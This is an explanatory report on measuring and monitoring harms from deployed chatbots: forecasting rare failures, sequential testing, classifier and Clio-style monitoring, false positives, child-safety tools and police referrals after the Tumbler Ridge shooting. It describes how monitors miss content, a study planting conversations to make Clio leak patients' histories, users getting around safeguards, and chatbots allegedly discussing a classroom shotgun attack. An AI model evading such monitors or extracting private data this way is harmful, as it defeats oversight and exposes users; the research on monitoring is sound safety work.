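*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that these assumptions can fail with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

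A rare kind of input may explain such a failure. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual and effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the trick 90% of the time, and the line will then describe only the ordinary queries. A release with 100,000 queries will contain about ten examples. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, but typically only about threefold on the toxic prompts.

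Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the large number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities by brute force. They altered a model to make harmful replies more common, counted them, and corrected the count for the alteration, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can matter a great deal. One paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A company that tests only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore badly misjudge the risk. Their forecasts for unseen queries were reliable, but covered a set only about twice as large as the test set.

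In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 queries to estimate the probability of rare behaviours, such as endless repetition, in models that outsiders can query but not inspect. They generated prompts artificially to follow a known distribution, and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

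A consumer AI company could best use these forecasts as a check between stages. It would use stage 1 data to predict the worst score in stage 2, then compare the prediction with the actual result. If the actual score was much higher, the company would have a reason to delay the next stage even though no one had been harmed. It would need a different method for harms such as dependence, which no single reply causes.

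### Looking at the results more than once

Staff need to check a stage's results every day because they may have to switch off a harmful feature quickly, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the end. When two versions are equally safe, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of falsely showing a difference. If staff repeat the test at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate and act on the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

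The same habit can also lead a product manager to widen the rollout too early. If they check the numbers every morning and expand on the first day the numbers pass, that day's result may be due to chance.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the standard remedies for the false alarms caused by repeated checking. A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter test at each. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Alpha spending lets the team divide the allowed false-alarm rate among its looks as the trial goes on. A confidence sequence gives a range for the true rate that stays valid however often anyone checks it. These ranges are wider than ordinary ones, so the team needs more data to reach the same certainty.

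Software companies already use such methods. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix continuously monitors its canary releases and automatically stops bad ones, while keeping its guarantee against false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) covers counts of events such as errors, and flagged conversations can be counted in the same way.

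Stop conditions need a similar calculation. Stage 2 of the companion's plan switches voice off after three serious failures in a week. If the true rate is one in 100,000 conversations, well below that limit, there will be 0.7 failures a week on average, and 3.4% of weeks will have three or more by chance. Over eight weeks, the chance of at least one of these false alarms is 24%. The company might accept this risk, but it should know the figure when it writes the plan.

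Lonkar adds that developers who change a system in response to a test result need fresh data to judge the new version. A fix made during a rollout can therefore mean that the company has to start counting clean conversations again. Three million clean conversations with one model are weak evidence about a retrained replacement, though they may still count as evidence if the company has only reworded a menu.

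### What a larger trial can still miss

Early users are rarely typical. Suppose an assistant's confusing answers about medicines harm one in 1,000 of its users over 75. This age group will make up 1% of users after the public release, but only 0.1% of the technology enthusiasts who sign up for the trial. A trial of 10,000 enthusiasts would include ten people over 75 and have a 1% chance of revealing the harm. Even a trial of 100,000 would have only a 9.5% chance. After a release to ten million people, about 100 older users would be harmed. Recruiting 3,000 people over 75 for the trial would give the company a 95% chance of seeing a case.

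Averages can hide the same problem after the trial. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a medical system's average performance can conceal a decline for particular groups of patients. They write about diagnostic and predictive systems, but their advice to monitor groups separately also applies to chatbots. They also distinguish a change in who uses the system from a change in what the right answer is. A rollout that enters a new country may face both, because the users differ and so does the correct helpline number.

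Misuse may develop only after launch, when a large user base makes attacks more worthwhile and people share working techniques. If so, the probability p rises over time, and a calculation based on the first month goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason not to treat an early rate as permanent.

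A short trial can miss harms that develop slowly, however many users it includes. If emotional dependence takes two months to develop, for example, a two-week trial cannot reveal it. OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that 10.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, but the observed rate was 32.1. The previous model's rate, 12.6, would have been a slightly better estimate. The error may have come from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Even an accurate count of such replies would not show how many users became dependent.

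A staged rollout can give early warning of harms that take weeks to appear if the company keeps track of its first users, who will reach their second month before most people have started. The company has to delay the next stage long enough to see those harms. It must also follow up with people who leave, since the product may have harmed some of them.

A larger sample also doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. A detector that cannot recognise a problem will miss it however many conversations the company checks. GPT-4o's favourable A/B test had this weakness.

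### Dividing harm by exposure

As a rollout widens, the number of reported harms will usually rise even if the product is getting safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident count depends on the frequency of harm per use, the amount of use, and people's readiness to report. To separate these factors, an analyst has to divide the harm by exposure, the number of occasions on which it could have occurred.

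Incident rates are easiest to measure for self-driving cars, because California requires the companies testing them to report collisions and also records the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues could therefore calculate collisions per mile and compare the results with a public database built from press reports. Incidents appeared in that database an average of 170 days after they happened, so a company that relied on such reports could finish an eight-week stage long before it learned what had gone wrong. The researchers also insist that a lack of recorded cases is not evidence that a harm hasn't occurred.

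Chatbot use has no standard unit of exposure comparable to miles driven, so the analyst must choose one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide and self-harm in 2.4 million conversations with American users seeking support in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number grew by two-thirds.

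The absolute figures are very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's data to every chatbot, and took the share of bad replies from tests on conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. Ordinary conversations about self-harm probably go better. The direction of the trend is more believable, but after accounting for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell.

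The choice of denominator can also make a product look safer than it is. If a company adds a popular coding tool and the total number of conversations doubles, the rate of self-harm failures per conversation halves, even though nothing has changed for users in distress. Dividing by the number of conversations about self-harm avoids this problem. For dependence, a better denominator might be the number of people who have used the companion for at least two months.

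## Monitoring a product in use

To calculate any of these rates, a company has to find the harmful conversations among millions of harmless ones. Software can check each message as it arrives or search for patterns across many conversations, and people have to read the doubtful cases. Each method misses things that another can catch.

### Checks during the conversation

Classifiers do most of the monitoring. Anthropic runs several at once on Claude's conversations, each designed to detect a different kind of violation. They are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Because they work in real time, they can affect the reply. For example, if one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add an instruction that steers Claude away from helping. The classifiers have to run efficiently because they process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words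 that models read and write.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) looked for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers by comparing their results with a Claude model's rating of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. They also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a creature could do. They often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked to have it translated, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unrestricted roleplay on sensitive themes. OpenAI has likewise admitted that some content got past its filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

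Software can check uploaded images with more certainty. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from each image and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that experts have verified. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A match is strong evidence, and no employee has to look through innocent users' photographs to find one. But hash matching cannot recognise a new image, such as one just generated with AI. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using hashes for known images and a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn for new ones.

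### Human reviewers and user reports

Software can detect that a conversation mentions a shooting much more easily than it can tell whether the user is planning one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers therefore look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which occasionally ends in a report to the police. Reviewers judge context better than software does, but they see only what people or software have flagged. The work is also repetitive and can be distressing.

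Users report wrongly refused requests and other annoyances, but they seldom report flattery. Appeals against bans are useful reports because they reveal the classifier's false positives. If many successful appeals come from crime novelists, the company knows to give the classifier more examples of legitimate crime writing.

### Patterns across many conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, partly to discover harms that no classifier was looking for. Clio works in four steps:

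1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Another Claude model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

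Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a company with 100 million conversations a day could analyse them all for about $49,000 a day, though a sample would usually be enough.

In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated and found a coordinated network producing spam. Anthropic also used Clio when it was less sure what to expect, such as after releasing Claude's computer use feature in October 2024 and in the months before that year's US election. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its policy forbids, such as writing campaign material.

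Clio is of little use for finding one person who is planning serious harm, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. It can also make ordinary use look suspicious. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if analysts ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so, however trivial the problem. Analysts should therefore let Claude answer that it found nothing notable.

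Hierarchical summarisation looks for patterns within a single account. A model summarises each interaction, then a model reads the summaries together for signs of misuse. This suits an agent that operates a computer, whose individual clicks reveal little. For example, a polite comment about a local election looks harmless even if it is one of 400 posted under different names as part of an influence campaign. The method can miss such a campaign if the early summaries leave out the names, because the later stage cannot recover them, or if the operator spreads the work over several accounts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the method as early research with room to improve.

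For threat intelligence, Anthropic's analysts study attackers by watching hacker forums, social media and messaging platforms and reading other companies' reports, then compare what they learn with activity on Claude. They also investigate accounts whose use suddenly changes. These methods can uncover a skilled attacker who knows how to avoid the classifiers, but they take a lot of expert time and work best on people who leave traces elsewhere.

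### The problem of false positives

Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it catches 99 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

If each reviewer can judge 200 conversations a day, the company needs about 500 reviewers on duty every day, which means employing about 700 if each works five days a week. A reviewer would see a real case about once every five shifts, after reading roughly 1,000 harmless conversations, and could easily stop paying attention.

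The company could add a second filter that examines only the flagged conversations and removes 99% of the false positives. The benefit is enormous, but the filter will also throw out some real cases:

| Second filter | Real cases reaching reviewers each day | False positives each day | Reviewers on duty | Harmful conversations missed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | about 500 | 1 |
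| Keeps 99% of real cases | 98 | 1,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Keeps 90% of real cases | 89 | 1,000 | 6 | 11 |
| Keeps 70% of real cases | 69 | 1,000 | 6 | 31 |

With a filter that keeps 90% of real cases, the company needs almost 500 fewer reviewers but misses ten more harmful conversations a day, or about 3,600 a year. It can easily accept that for spam. For threats to kill someone, the company should probably accept more false positives and hire more reviewers. It can also reduce the harm from a miss by letting the first classifier trigger mild responses by itself, such as showing a crisis line, which does little harm if the user didn't need it.

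The second filter must be able to correct the first one's mistakes. If both are similar models reading the same message, they will probably make the same mistakes. The second filter could read the whole conversation or the account's history instead. It can also be slower and more expensive, because it handles only one conversation in 1,000. Even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation, it adds only 10% to the total computing cost.

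One candidate is a model that reads the company's written policy and reasons about whether a message breaks it, such as the gpt-oss-safeguard models OpenAI has released. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that on one moderation test, these models scored 82.9% on a measure that combines false positives and missed cases, compared with 79.8% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI warns that they can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate.

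Checking what the second filter discards is hard. The 90% filter discards about ten real cases a day along with 99,000 false positives, so staff who read a random 1,000 of the discarded conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a real case. Testing the filter on known harmful conversations works better, as it does for the first classifier.

### OpenAI's child-safety tools

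In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse images that hash matching cannot recognise. It is free to approved organisations and gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so reviewers would look at about 320 innocent images instead of 800.

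Such classifiers are hard to build because possessing the training images is usually a crime. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub for this material. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some other developers instead combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This combination can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

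Early users' results varied. Reviewers at fal, an AI media company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a ban depends on a company's rules as well as on the image, but a classifier's results do depend on where and how a company uses it.

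OpenAI also published test results by estimated race, which show a serious weakness. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. This means it was between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child. OpenAI's overall figures would not have shown this gap. Other vendors don't publish such results, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

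An approved organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says ROOST's free software, Coop, supports both, so a small company could meet this condition without paying for its own system. The company would still need someone to review the images.

OpenAI's November release also included a 24-hour pause in access and ChatGPT warnings that interrupt people looking for abuse material and direct them to help. OpenAI is offering child-safety police units a tool for searching long chat logs, and has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange warning signs of child exploitation. Lantern could help with offenders who use a chatbot for one step and a social network for the next.

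### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many people showed signs of three kinds of trouble. Staff had written detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions, and estimated how often the signs appeared in actual use. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million a week, which implies these minimum numbers:

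| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. They also cover a single week, and the number over a year could be much larger. A user who mentioned a plan once would count in the second row, though City AM's *ChatGPT* described the people in that row as having "routine suicidal thoughts". The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, since people already in trouble may turn to it for help.

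OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially. Because these signs are so rare, even small error rates can change the estimates substantially. If OpenAI's system caught every case of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, the true figure would be about 160,000 people instead of 560,000. If it flagged nobody wrongly but missed half the real cases, the figure would be 1.12 million. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false flags and missed cases but doesn't publish the error rates needed to correct the estimates.

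Suicidal thoughts are common enough that reviewing even the correct flags would take a large staff. If 0.05% of 100 million messages contain signs of them, the classifier in the earlier example would correctly flag 49,500 messages and wrongly flag 100,000. Only about a third of the flags would be right, but those alone would occupy almost 250 reviewers. Most of these users will get help only if the chatbot itself replies well.

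Even experts often disagree about what a good reply is. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who decided by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Any estimate of how often ChatGPT responds badly therefore depends partly on who grades the replies.

OpenAI estimated that its latest GPT-5 update gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in conversations about mental health emergencies or suicide, and about 80% fewer in conversations involving emotional reliance. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, so the results don't contradict each other. The clinicians' result is more convincing because they had relevant training,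 though OpenAI had recruited them.

The newer GPT-5.4 rate for emotional reliance counts bad replies (32.1 in every 100,000), while the table counts messages with signs that a user was attached to ChatGPT (0.03%). Because the two rates measure different things, their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Better detection can protect privacy as well as save money, because a stranger reads an innocent person's conversation whenever a false positive reaches a reviewer. In the example with 100 million daily conversations, reviewers would read 36.5 million harmless ones a year without the second filter and 365,000 with it.

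Clio shows that users' privacy depends heavily on the purpose of the monitoring. When Anthropic uses it for research, Clio drops groups with too few people or conversations, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that this research gives employees no access to raw conversations. For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off both protections so that it can find and act against individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see the results, and some of them may then read flagged conversations. Switching off the protections is justifiable because nobody can stop a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it, but companies should clearly explain to users how safety monitoring differs from research.

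Outside researchers have also challenged the protections in the research version. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. They then planted conversations designed to make Clio reveal a particular patient's details in its summaries. Knowing only the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they extracted were almost always correct. Tamkin and colleagues' own audit of 5,000 conversations had found no private information in the final summaries, but it did not test deliberate attempts to extract it.

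Anthropic later gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from summaries it was about to publish, and they could not. The company considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance, and most of the planted text would fall outside the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a malicious researcher involved in the study, or an acquaintance of one, might know enough to try. The Imperial audit is good evidence that the data already published is safe, but weaker evidence about future studies with more outside researchers. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which should make the attack harder.

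Some conversations escape most monitoring. Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data. A classifier could still check an unretained conversation as it passed through the servers, and the company could count the flags. But reviewers could not read the conversation later, and staff could not search it for a harm they learned about afterwards.

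Encrypting messages on their way to the company makes little difference to monitoring, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can answer. If the model runs on the user's own device, or on hardware designed to block the company's access, the company may see nothing. Checks could still run there and block a reply or show a helpline without informing anyone. That may be enough for an adult drafting letters, but it is a poor arrangement for a teenager's companion app, where harm may develop over months and someone needs to be able to review earlier conversations.

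### What outsiders can check

A few outsiders have been able to study real conversations indirectly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic had no right to suppress unflattering results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

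The researchers in the pilot, though, studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, not Anthropic's safety monitoring. They saw only Clio's summaries, so if a badly worded question produced misleading groups of conversations, they couldn't check the originals. Anthropic also edited or removed about 2% to 3% of the groups in each study because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It had good reason not to publish instructions for attackers, but outsiders could have learned the most from those groups about how the safeguards fail.

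Companies' transparency reports usually count actions, such as accounts closed or cases reported to NCMEC. NCMEC can confirm how many reports it received, but this total has the same weakness as other incident counts and can also rise because detection has improved. Anthropic's public threat intelligence reports describe cases its analysts found, so readers can't tell from them how many the analysts missed. Mengesha and colleagues looked for complete public data on chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm and found none.

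Publishing more can also make a company look worse than its rivals. In one of Mengesha and colleagues' counts, the assessed number of harms rose by four to five orders of magnitude between two periods because of two items. One was OpenAI's own statement about users with suicidal thoughts. A company that had never measured the problem would have added nothing to the total.

Common standards would reduce that penalty. For each serious harm, companies could publish the share of known cases their systems catch, the share of flags that reviewers confirm, and how long flags wait for review, all broken down by language and user group. OpenAI's image classifier card already gives some of these figures for one tool. NCMEC could also run the same set of images through every company's classifier, which would show whether OpenAI's racial gap is unusual.

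Chatbot conversations are easier to test from outside, because researchers can open accounts and pretend to be users in trouble. Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens found failures that could easily have been missed in OpenAI's own averages. But such testers see only the chatbot's replies, not whether a classifier flagged the conversation or anyone read it. A company could agree to tell testers afterwards which of their accounts it flagged and how long each waited for a reviewer.

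## Acting on harmful use: from warnings to police referrals

Once a reviewer decides that a flagged conversation is dangerous, the company has to choose how to respond. Reporting someone to the police requires far better evidence than refusing a request, because a mistaken report can bring armed officers to their door, while a mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes of their time. More than one person should look at the evidence before the company makes a report.

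### The range of responses

OpenAI has publicly described most of its responses to violence, self-harm and child abuse. In rough order of severity, they are:

| Response | Who decides | Evidence | What a user can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or steering a reply | The model, sometimes prompted by a classifier | The request and the conversation around it | Rephrase the request or report the reply |
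| Showing a crisis line | The model | Signs of distress | Ignore it |
| Ending a chat | ChatGPT, automatically | Signs of a fixation on violence | Presumably start another chat |
| Warning | Mostly software | Signs that the user is looking for forbidden material | Ignore it, at the risk of a stronger response |
| Temporary suspension | OpenAI | Several chats that ChatGPT has ended for the same reason | Wait, or probably appeal |
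| Ban | Trained reviewers | The flagged messages, surrounding conversation and past behaviour | Appeal |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Software and trained reviewers | Signs of acute distress or serious risk of self-harm | Explain, since nobody can unsend the notice |
| Law enforcement referral | Investigators, with expert advice in difficult cases | An imminent and credible risk to other people | OpenAI describes no appeal |

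The mildest responses are automatic because they have to come during the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to provide tactics for violence but to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes, without operational detail. When users seem distressed, ChatGPT shows local crisis lines and encourages them to contact someone they trust.

Ending a chat is a harder choice because it stops ChatGPT from reinforcing a user's fixation but also gives up any chance of calming them down, which is another of OpenAI's aims. Some users will move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. OpenAI could learn whether ending chats helps by checking how many people return to the same subject in a new one.

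A case doesn't have to go through these responses in order, and a single message may justify a police referral. A ban depends on whether the user broke the rules, while a referral depends on whether somebody is in danger. A teenager who asks for bomb instructions to impress friends may deserve a ban without being a threat to anyone. A man planning to kill his wife might ask only about her work schedule, which breaks no rule a classifier could recognise.

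### Bans, appeals and second accounts

OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions and says it reviews the appeals "to confirm the outcome". That wording doesn't show whether a new reviewer looks at the case. This matters because someone who has already judged a conversation dangerous will tend to judge it the same way again. Users also need to know which rule they supposedly broke. A company may have good reason not to reveal exactly which words triggered the classifier, but it can name the rule and the approximate date.

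An appeal can restore the account of a novelist wrongly banned for writing a murder scene, but it cannot undo a police visit. A company should therefore check a referral thoroughly before making it, for example by having a second investigator argue that the user is harmless.

A banned user can also come back. When OpenAI bans someone, it may close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Companies can look for linked accounts by comparing phone numbers, payment cards and devices, but a determined user can change all three, and family members may share them. A ban can also make danger harder to recognise, because someone who gets back in starts with a clean history, and reviewers may treat the first alarming message on the new account as a one-off.

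### Telling a parent or a friend

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They cannot read their teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety. This limit is sensible because a teenager may be confiding in ChatGPT about the parent.

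OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement for adults, who can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if the user seems to have discussed self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. Because users choose the contact in advance, notifying that person intrudes on their privacy much less than calling the police would. The feature does little for people who have nobody to nominate, and they may be at higher risk.

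The parental alerts have performed badly in one outside test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the source of Common Sense Media's adverse findings in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No alert about these subjects arrived. The result might differ for accounts with a longer history, but parents who have just linked an account will expect the alerts to work and may take silence to mean that their child is fine.

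### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policy. It did not refer her to the police because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

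According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, a spokesperson said the threshold at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the new account only after her name became public, and then gave it to investigators. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

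Some of the facts that now make the danger look obvious were unknown in June 2025. The second account didn't exist yet. US prosecutors, who have charged an acquaintance with conspiracy, say in their complaint that the pair discussed preparing the attack from November 2025 onwards. OpenAI's reviewers presumably also did not know that police had been to the home several times over her mental health, or that officers had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner.

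The reviewers knew that a user had written about gun violence for days and that the messages were serious enough for a ban. It is still disputed how alarming the messages were. The Government of British Columbia (2026) calls them "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Early in the controversy, outsiders couldn't judge the messages because OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the Canadian government or the public, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. In September a news article described alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT discussed a shotgun attack in a classroom, and the province's attorney general told The Canadian Press that she was shocked. Unlike the reviewers, anyone reading such exchanges now knows what happened afterwards.

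The parties also disagree about who made the decision. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that political and public relations considerations played no part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the plaintiffs are right, a better threshold alone would not have been enough, because that team could still have overruled the investigators.

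By OpenAI's account, the failure was largely due to the rule's requirement that a threat be "imminent". The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still reached a terrible result. A user has little reason to tell a chatbot the date of an attack, and may not have chosen one. By the time a threat is clearly imminent, the company may have banned the user and lost the ability to monitor them.

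### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter states that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under its revised rules. A case can meet the new criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. The criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, so OpenAI must now be reading "imminent" more broadly than its reviewers did in 2025. OpenAI also made this judgement with hindsight. A better test would be to remove the name from the old file, mix it with files from users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case.

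Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the looser criteria as a new promise, but the letter says OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. OpenAI could then have checked recently banned accounts against the new criteria, and might have found this one. The letter doesn't mention any such check. Whenever a company lowers its referral threshold, it should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

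OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April 2026 Altman told the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Lee, *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*).

That month OpenAI also said that its staff use structured criteria to assess the risk in escalated cases, and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. Such criteria make different investigators more likely to treat the same case alike, but OpenAI hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether they would catch a case like Tumbler Ridge.

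In July OpenAI began alerting parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. On 30 October it announced further limits, due to begin rolling out within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

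These limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even when the information is available elsewhere online. They make ChatGPT less useful to a historian of school shootings, but OpenAI can't check who is a historian, and a chatbot can do something for a would-be attacker that a web search doesn't, which is to assemble scattered facts into a reconstruction. Restricting comparisons makes particular sense if some attackers treat earlier death tolls as records to beat.

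OpenAI will also restrict the practical information teenagers can get about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be more cautious with any user whose recent chats contain warning signs, a term the announcement doesn't define. The new powers to end chats and pause accounts are part of the same set of changes. OpenAI is still developing notices to tell parents about pauses. Until those exist, a parent may learn of a ban but not of the repeated violent conversations that came before it, when there was more time to help.

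### Counting referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

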